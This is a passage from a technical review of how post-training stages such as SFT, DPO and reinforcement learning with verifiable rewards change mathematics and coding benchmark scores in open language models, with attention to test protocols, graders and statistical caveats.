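The team also tried having the model write two answers to each mathematics problem during training, using a reward model to pick the better one, and applying DPO to the pair. They had trained this reward model first on general preferences and then on mathematics pairs. After 200,000 sampled answers, GSM8K scores had improved little or not at all, and MATH scores had fallen. Like training with verifiable rewards, and unlike ordinary DPO, this method uses answers the model has just written. It differs from training with verifiable rewards mainly in the reward,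 which suggests that checking answers matters more than how recently the model wrote them, although the team did not explore the method very far.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a general reward model's score to the verifiable reward. This gave lower GSM8K scores than the verifiable reward alone and made the average over all tests noisier, perhaps because the reward model's score does not depend on correctness.

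Training with verifiable rewards also worked when it started from an SFT checkpoint instead of a DPO checkpoint. The model eventually earned as much reward on the training problems, but it drifted further from its starting point and usually scored lower on tests. Lowering the penalty on drift let the model drift further, and its average score over all tests usually fell as drift increased.

Lambert and colleagues compare PPO and DPO for preference training but report only averages over 12 tests, including safety and everyday chat, so their comparison does not show which method is better for mathematics and code. A 6-point loss on GSM8K would lower the average by only half a point, and a gain on another test could hide it. PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's, with a reward model that the team trained once and did not tune. Ivison and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which PPO beat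 DPO by a few points on reasoning and coding, is better evidence.

### OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI applied the same recipe to OLMo 2, a family of models it pretrained itself. OLMo 2 is fully open, meaning the institute released the training data and code as well as the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports GSM8K and MATH scores after each post-training stage at four sizes. It reports no coding scores for these stages because post-training did not target coding.

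The team also trained the base models, so it published their GSM8K scores from two points in pretraining. The final phase of pretraining, called mid-training, uses selected text, and the checkpoint at its end is the base model. About a fifth of the 7B model's mid-training data was mathematics.

| Size | GSM8K before mid-training | GSM8K, base model | GSM8K, SFT | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, verifiable reward |
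|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 68.3 |
| 7B | 24.1 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| 13B | 37.3 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| 32B | 56.2 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 87.6 |

| Size | MATH, SFT | MATH, DPO | MATH, verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 13.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| 7B | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| 13B | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
| 32B | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 |

The largest gains on GSM8K came from mid-training, before post-training began. At every model size, mid-training added more points (between 22.6 and 43.4) than SFT, DPO and the verifiable reward combined. The mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems and millions of synthetic problems in the same style. In a trial on the 7B model, about 200 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with ordinary web text, raised the score on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems from 28.5 to more than 60.

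The form of the solutions mattered as much as their content. In another trial, the score fell to 25.0 with synthetic word problems whose solutions were short programs, and rose to 65.5 when a language model rewrote those solutions as ordinary written reasoning. This resembles the SFT results on LLaMA, where worked solutions in plain language gave the largest gains.

The base model had already had so much practice that SFT could add little. The apparent gain from SFT was 8.3 points at 1B, 7.1 at 7B and 1.2 at 13B, and at 32B the score fell by 0.4. These changes are approximate because the team tested the base models in a separate evaluation, while it gave the later checkpoints eight examples formatted as a conversation.

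The 16 changes after SFT, across four model sizes, two tests and two training stages, were measured with the same test protocol and are all positive. All but one exceed the paired threshold, the exception being the 1B model's gain of 0.9 points on MATH during DPO. DPO raised GSM8K by 6.0 to 8.0 points at every size, and training with the verifiable reward added another 1.9 to 9.3. DPO lowered the MATH score of Tülu 3 405B, but it did not lower any score here.

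The verifiable reward helped the smallest model most. At 1B, it provided 9.3 of the 16.2 points gained on GSM8K after SFT, and 6.6 of the 7.5 gained on MATH. At 32B, DPO provided most of the gain on both tests, and its 10.9-point gain on MATH was almost twice the next largest DPO gain. One likely reason is that the team filtered the 32B preference data further, keeping a synthetic mathematics solution as the preferred answer only if its result agreed with the majority of five attempts, which is a rough check of correctness. The model's size may also explain part of the difference.

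The 13B gains of 5.1 and 4.0 points are somewhat flattering, because the team decided to continue training based on test scores. After the first run with the verifiable reward, the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version, so the team ran two more rounds, one on GSM8K problems and one on MATH problems, and released the result. The team also tried several settings at each stage, and up to four random seeds with the final settings.

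The algorithm also differed by model size, with PPO used for the 7B and 13B models and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the 1B and 32B models. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt with one another, so it needs no value model. The results do not show which algorithm works better, because each size was trained with only one.

### OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended the verifiable reward to programming and general chat. Unlike Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it included code in the final stage of training. The release has several lines of models that start from the same base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 of the 7B checkpoints, gives the size of the data for most training stages.

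| OLMo 3 7B line | Starting point | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which writes out long reasoning before answering | Base model | Answers from two teacher models | About 200,000 pairs | About 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct, which answers directly | The Think SFT checkpoint | About 2.2 million examples | About 260,000 pairs | Same stage as Think |
| RL-Zero | Base model | None | None | About 105,000 prompts for each version |

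Comparing stages within these lines requires care. Instruct SFT starts from a checkpoint that has already learned long reasoning, so a change from the base model to Instruct SFT reflects two rounds of SFT. The base model had also seen instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare it for post-training. The reinforcement learning stage also has no penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint, so the model can move further from it than Tülu 3 could.

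Ettinger and colleagues write that the Think models improved at each stage. In their tests, OLMo 3.1 32B Think, a version trained for longer with reinforcement learning, scored 96.2 on MATH and 91.5 on HumanEval+, while OLMo 2 32B Instruct scored 49.2 and 44.4. OLMo 2's own report gives a MATH score of 49.7, only half a point higher, so the two sets of tests seem comparable. Nearly everything changed between the two releases, including the pretraining data, the use of long reasoning and the verifiable rewards for code, so the 47-point gains cannot be credited to the rewards alone.

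RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO, as in Bansal and colleagues' smaller experiments. It has separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general mixture. Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data because of two problems in earlier work. If a base model has seen the test problems, a meaningless reward can seem to work as well as a real one, and a better prompt format can raise scores more than reinforcement learning does. Both problems could affect any gain from a verifiable reward, including the gains described above.

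Apertus 1.5 8B, a newer fully open model, puts reinforcement learning before DPO. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), its developers released checkpoints after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, and a further alignment stage, in that order. Running the same mathematics tests on these checkpoints would show whether preference training lowers a score that reinforcement learning has just raised. In Tülu 3, training with verifiable rewards came last, so it could still reverse any drop caused by DPO.

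### Which problems improve

A stage table shows how many problems a model solved but not which ones. A modest gain in the total would be more likely to be luck if a verifiable reward improved different problems in each run than if it improved the same ones. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether runs improve the same problems, using 18 post-training runs by different groups, nearly all of them reinforcement learning. The runs started from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Ten used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model in the sense used here. Eight used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which doesn't count as a base model because it had already learned from another model's long reasoning.

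Duan tested the models on up to 1,532 competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem for the trained models and usually 256 for the starting models. The analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10 percent of attempts. For each run, the gain on a problem is the trained model's success rate minus the starting model's.

To measure agreement, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged the gains within each half, and computed the correlation r between the two averages across problems. With two equal halves, the reliability R of the average over all runs is

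$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and √R is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach with the average gain. If the halves agreed perfectly, the ceiling would be 1, and if they had nothing in common, it would be 0.

Among runs with no shared lineage, the ceiling was 0.89 for the DeepSeek model and 0.90 for the Qwen model. A ceiling of 0.90 means the two halves correlated at about 0.68. Agreement was the same on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, which are newer than the training data of the DeepSeek runs. Every run's gain subtracts the same estimate of the starting success rate, so an error in that estimate would make the runs look more alike than they are. When Duan used separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell only to 0.80 and 0.84.

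Single runs are much less predictable than the average. The shared effect explains 28 percent of the variation in one run's gains for the DeepSeek model and 36 percent for the Qwen model. Random variation in the answers explains 5 to 7 percent, and the rest is specific to the run. Two runs with the same total score could therefore differ on many individual problems.

Some of the shared gain also comes from formatting, because the Qwen model often failed to end with a final answer in the required box and reinforcement learning corrected this. Duan's main analysis leaves out problems where the model failed this way in more than a quarter of attempts. It also leaves out problems that the starting model never solved, so the results do not show whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it.

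The starting model's success rate on a problem was a poor predictor of the average gain, with correlations of 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model. The success rate of a larger model from the same family predicted the gain better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. For the DeepSeek model, the ceiling on the correlation for these problems was 0.95, so the larger model's success rate accounts for only 0.52²/0.95², or 30 percent, of the predictable variance. The gains of another group's existing checkpoint predicted those of a new run better than any measure of the starting model did, with correlations of 0.52 against 0.36 for DeepSeek and 0.34 against 0.17 for Qwen.

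The two starting models improved on largely different problems. On the 152 problems that both solved in some attempts but no more than half, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.42. Two models of the same size are too few to establish a general rule, but the low correlation suggests that verifiable rewards may have helped Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 on different problems, even though both were trained with the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

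## Base and instruct pairs in recent open releases

Many open releases contain only two checkpoints, the base model and the finished chat model, which developers often label "instruct". The gap between their scores combines the effects of every post-training stage, so a gain in one stage can hide a loss in another. For example, the MATH score of Tülu 3 405B fell during preference training but was higher at release than after SFT, so the drop is visible only in the score of the intermediate checkpoint.

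When a developer releases both the base and instruct versions of a model, outsiders can test both themselves instead of relying on scores that the developer may have measured in different ways. They still have to decide how to prompt each one fairly. Researchers who have tested such pairs disagree about whether instruction tuning helps with mathematics, and much of the disagreement comes from how they ran the tests.

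### GSM8K with 20 attempts

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pairs of open models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It scored every model at pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right.

| Model | No examples, base → instruct | Change | Eight examples, base → instruct | Change |
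|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | −1.7 | 83.3 → 85.8 | +2.6 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 → 72.0 | −14.5 | 93.3 → 90.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 → 61.9 | +5.2 | 73.9 → 81.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 → 67.9 | −29.7 | 93.0 → 96.1 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | −30.7 | 96.2 → 97.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | −32.7 | 95.4 → 91.5 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | −26.7 | 97.1 → 95.8 | −1.3 |
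| Kimi K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | −31.2 | 97.9 → 95.8 | −2.1 |

With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base and instruct models each scored higher in four comparisons. Without examples, the base model scored higher in seven, by 27 to 33 points in five of them. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how a prompt draws out a model's reasoning, so that an instruct model relies more on worked examples.

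The scores without examples look more like a problem with the test than a loss of ability. Qwen3 0.6B Instruct scored 84.8, while the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Instruct scored 67.6. All five instruct models with 8 billion or more parameters scored between 58 and 70, although each solved more than 91 percent of the same problems when given examples. It seems more likely that the larger models often reached the right number but the scorer did not count it.

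The required answer format may be responsible. Munjal and colleagues told the instruct models to reply in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer, and used a program to repair malformed replies. Their prompt told the model to think step by step and then "generate the required score", which suits the medical test in the same paper better than a math word problem. Worked examples may have made the expected answer clearer. The base models didn't have to write JSON, because a small language model extracted the first final answer from each of their outputs.

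The base models also had a better chance of benefiting from 20 attempts. For them, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily, so that every attempt begins differently. For the instruct models, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T changes the odds between two possible next tokens from $p_1/p_2$ to

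$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

Sampling at temperature 0.05 raises each token's probability to the 20th power before renormalizing, so a token twice as probable as the next is chosen about a million times as often. Most of the 20 answers will therefore be nearly identical, and pass@20 will be close to pass@1. If a model solves a problem on 30 percent of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 is $1-0.7^{20}$, or 99.9 percent. If the 20 answers are all copies of one attempt, the chance is only 30 percent.

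This difference in decoding could easily account for the 3.9-point lead of the Llama 3 70B base model with eight examples. The lead is about 51 problems, far more than chance would explain, but it comes from comparing 20 varied attempts with 20 similar ones. Decoding cannot explain why the instruct models did so much worse without examples, because Munjal and colleagues used the same decoding in both settings. Testing both kinds of model with identical sampling would settle the question, but they left that to future work.

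The appendix limits the instruct models' answers to 8,192 tokens but gives no limit for the base models. It also does not mention a chat template, the markup that separates the user's message from the reply in a chat model's training data. Without the template, a prompt is unlike the instruct model's training conversations, and the model's answers may be worse.

### MATH under two graders

Munjal and colleagues also tested the 500-problem MATH subset, where the instruct models did better. They scored the same answers with two programs, a commonly used grader and a newer one called Math-Verify.

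| Model | Standard grader, base → instruct | Change | Math-Verify, base → instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.0 → 78.0 | +3.0 | 73.8 → 79.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM 3B | 72.0 → 86.2 | +14.2 | 70.2 → 81.8 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0 → 67.2 | +38.2 | 33.6 → 64.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 → 73.4 | −12.4 | 83.0 → 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8 → 78.0 | −10.8 | 85.2 → 84.4 | −0.8 |
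| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 → 59.8 | +7.2 | 53.2 → 56.8 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 → 95.2 | +5.4 | 86.0 → 89.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8 → 94.2 | +0.4 | 89.0 → 88.6 | −0.4 |

Changing the grader removed the two large losses. For Qwen3 14B, Math-Verify raised the instruct score by 6.4 points and lowered the base score by 3.6, which cut the gap from 10.8 points to 0.8. Both programs make mistakes. Among the answers that Munjal and colleagues checked by hand, Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a different LaTeX command for it, and both programs rejected a bare "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets.

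Both 3B models gained substantially under either grader. The Llama model gained 38.2 points under one and 30.6 under the other, even though the decoding method favoured its base version. For the five models with 8 billion or more parameters, the Math-Verify changes range from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Of these, only DeepSeek's gain of 3.4 exceeds the paired threshold, which is about 2.9 points at DeepSeek's accuracy.

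Munjal and colleagues offer two further results as evidence against instruct models, but both are weak. They compare scores on MATH with scores on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 problems altered so that the original solution method no longer works. Kimi K2 Instruct scored 94.2 on MATH and 76.3 on Math-Perturb Hard. But their table covers only instruct models, so it is unclear whether the base models would have fallen less. The scores also depend on the grading program. Qwen3 14B scored 39.8 under one program and 68.1 under the other.

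The other result comes from MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. Without examples, the base model beat the instruct model in six of the eight pairs, with the largest gaps for Llama 3 3B (33.1 points) and SmolLM 3B (22.6). These two base models have identical scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, and their totals (61.89 and 62.08) differ by about two problems. They are 30 points apart on GSM8K, so at least one of the MedCalc rows is probably a copying or processing error. In another MedCalc table, the Qwen3 0.6B base model with one example has the same scores as the Qwen3 8B base model with none.

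### Problems lost and gained

Totals cannot show whether an instruct model solves the same problems as its base model. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of checkpoints question by question. For N questions, let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not. The shares of questions lost and gained are

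$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\;a_i^{\text{post}}=0\},\qquad BT=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\;a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

F stands for forgetting and BT for backward transfer, the continual learning term for improvement on earlier tasks. The total score changes by BT − F. A paired significance test needs both counts, but tables of scores at each training stage omit them.

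On multiple-choice tests, some answers change from right to wrong only because a lucky guess became an unlucky one. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. The expected share of questions lost by chance is then

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})$$

where $\bar a$ is accuracy. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. They subtract this from F. In their example, accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80 to 70 percent and raw forgetting is 10 percent. They put the corrected figure at about 6 percent, but their formula gives 10 − 2, or 8.

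Mathematics questions that require a written answer need no such correction, because there are no answer options to guess from. Harmon and colleagues used six sets of these questions, including the 500-problem MATH subset and two years of AIME. The table gives the averages for instruction tuning. The base and instruct scores come from the upper limits they list for how much a model could have lost or gained. On these questions, those limits equal the model's accuracy before and after training.

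| Model | Base | Lost | Gained | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 2.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.8 | 2.6 | 18.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14.5 | 2.8 | 21.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.7 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | 7.8 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10.6 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 11.8 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 13.4 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 34.7 |
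| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 14.0 |

All nine instruct models scored higher than their base models, by 6.5 to 21.3 points. Each also failed between 19 and 43 percent of the problems that its base model had solved. Some of these losses are due to chance, because Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. If both checkpoints solve a problem half the time, a single run of each has a one in four chance of showing a loss even when ability has not changed.

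The base models' prompts included worked examples and the instruct models' prompts did not, so the gains reflect both training and the change of prompt. Both had the same sampling settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the instruct models received their chat templates where these existed. The difference was greater on MMLU, which supplied most of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, because the base models answered without writing out any reasoning while the instruct models reasoned step by step. The gains of 16 to 19 points that the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models made on those questions partly reflect that difference.

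Scores in subjects other than mathematics sometimes fell after instruction tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, guessing-corrected accuracy on two tasks about sports and films fell from 79.1 to 46.2. Its average across all subjects rose only from 54.5 to 55.1, because a loss of 10.8 points almost cancelled a gain of 11.4.

Harmon and colleagues caution that a loss may mean only that the prompt no longer draws out an answer the model still knows, and that a gain often means the prompt now draws out an answer the base model already knew. They found large gains in mathematics at every model size, while Munjal and colleagues found them mainly in small models. Test conditions help explain the difference, since Harmon's suited instruct models and Munjal's suited base models. The two teams also tested different generations of models, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

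Post-training can sometimes produce a better model from a base than the instruct model in the same release. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B scored 33.4 on the written-answer problems, while QwQ-32B, which was trained from the same base to write out long reasoning, scored 72.3, only 1.1 points below the base. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 8B, trained on another model's reasoning, scored 52.4, compared with 14.0 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

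### One base model, two kinds of training

None of these pairs separates the effect of SFT from that of the reinforcement learning or preference training that followed it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning directly by applying each to the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. For SFT, they had Qwen3-32B write solutions, once with its long reasoning mode on and once with it off, and kept those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on the same problems and rewarded correct answers.

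| Training | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.4 | 13.0 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
| SFT on short solutions | 77.2 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 85.0 | 52.0 | 25.0 | 21.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 55.7 | 33.8 | 40.6 |

On the MATH subset, reinforcement learning and SFT on long reasoning gave similar gains, since the difference of 2.8 points is just below the paired threshold. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems chosen so that models are unlikely to have trained on them, both SFT versions lost accuracy (6.2 and 7.8 points), while the reinforcement learning version gained 10.9 points, although none of the three had trained on any code.

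Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning does. They also tested more than 20 published models, using an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index gives too much weight to tests on which the base model scored very low. In the controlled experiment, the reinforcement learning model's score on one planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, which accounted for about 87 percent of its gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. The table lists the model's average on those four tests as 60.0, but the individual scores average 51.0.

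Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in how much models forgot. Their models also differed in starting checkpoint, amount of data and range of subjects, which could have hidden a real difference. They found that models trained on a narrow range of subjects forgot more, which fits the losses in programming after SFT on mathematics alone. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of the training method, but it covers only one base model.

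Qwen3-14B-Base also shows how much the test protocol can affect a MATH score. Huan and colleagues measured 60.4 percent, while Munjal and colleagues measured 88.8 or 85.2, depending on the grader, for the same weights on the same 500 problems. Subtracting 60.4 from the instruct model's Math-Verify score of 84.4 would suggest that instruction tuning added 24 points, but the comparison within Munjal and colleagues' study showed a loss of 0.8 points.

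### Base models on agentic coding tests

Newer coding tests require writing more than a single function. SWE-bench Verified gives the model a software repository and a description of a real problem in it. The model has to find the relevant files and edit them so that the project's tests pass. The model works through a harness, a program that runs commands from the model's output and returns the results. Each command, or tool call, has to follow a strict format.

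A base model has had no post-training in that format, and small error rates add up over a long task. A hypothetical model that writes a valid command 90 percent of the time has only a 4 percent chance of writing 30 in a row. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified without any help. The table shows each base model's result beside the score of its family's finished model. The NVIDIA team also ran its own SFT for three of the families, using the same data and settings each time.

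| Family | Base model | After NVIDIA's SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | not tested | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.0 | not tested | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 |

Five of the six base models solved nothing, so comparing base and finished scores mostly shows that post-training taught the models to operate the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 80.6 points, for example, do not measure how much programming it learned. The exception, Qwen 3.5, had the best base score but only the fourth-best finished score. Yu and colleagues suspect that its base version was already familiar with the agent format.

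The SFT column is the closest these models have to a table of scores by training stage. One round of SFT on 16.8 billion tokens brought the three models to between 73 and 88 percent of their finished versions' scores. The remaining 7 to 10 points cannot be attributed to later stages, because the finished models were not trained from NVIDIA's checkpoints and their developers used different data. Most of the finished models' scores are also published figures, which the developers may have measured with a different harness.

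HumanEval does not fill the gap. Yu and colleagues compared the scores of ten base models on several older coding tests with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the ten finished models. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model i's places in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. MBPP had a correlation of 0.09 and HumanEval −0.39. With ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so HumanEval scores did not indicate which base model would make the best coding agent. One reason is that strong base models score close together on these tests. MBPP scores ranged only from 67 to 86, while the finished models' SWE-bench scores ranged from 39 to 81.

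### Estimating results before post-training

Yu and colleagues propose to measure a base model at a single point in a task instead of asking it to complete the whole task. They first recorded successful attempts by strong finished models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They then replayed each attempt and looked for the first edit after which the project's tests passed:

$$T^{*}=\min\{T\in C: V(P_{\le T})=1\}$$

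C is the set of steps that change the code, $P_{\le T}$ is the combined edit up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass. The base model sees everything before this decisive step, including many correctly formatted commands, and needs to supply only what comes next. The team scored the base models in three ways:

- **Probability of the successful edit.** The score is the number of bits per byte (BPB) that the model needs to encode the recorded action, $-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j}\log_2 p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j})$, where |B| is the action's length in bytes. Lower is better.
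- **Choice among edits.** The model picks the successful edit from four options, and the other three are edits that failed the same tests.
- **Completion.** The model continues from the decisive step up to 32 times, and the project's tests decide whether any attempt succeeds.

Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the first score comparable between models that split text differently. In one comparison, the Qwen 3.5 base model scored 0.092 bits per byte and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149. For a 1,000-byte action, that is 92 bits against 149, so Qwen gave the recorded action a probability $2^{57}$ times as high.

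With attempts from DeepSWE, a separate set of programming tasks, the rank correlations with the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores were 0.964 for the probability score, 0.867 for the choice and 0.951 for completion. Among ten models, a correlation of 0.964 is as if three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking had swapped places. The best older test, RepoBench, which asks models to complete code using other files in the repository, reached 0.830. Scoring every step of the recorded attempts instead of only the decisive one lowered the probability score's correlation to 0.915.

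These correlations show how well the measures rank models, not what scores the models will get. They are based on ten models and have no error bars, and the finished models came from different laboratories with different post-training. The experiment with identical SFT addresses the last problem, and all three measures ranked its three models correctly. But random guessing would rank three models correctly one time in six, and Yu and colleagues found weaker agreement for some measures when they used attempts from other sets of tasks.

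Choosing among edits is the least convincing measure by itself. The three base models picked the right option 33 to 36 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent, and their scores differed by less than three points. Completion is closer to real work, and the same models succeeded on 13, 35 and 47 percent of the decisive steps. But it only measures whether a model can finish a task that a much stronger model has nearly solved, and the result depends on the computing setup. One model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7 percent when the team reran the test.
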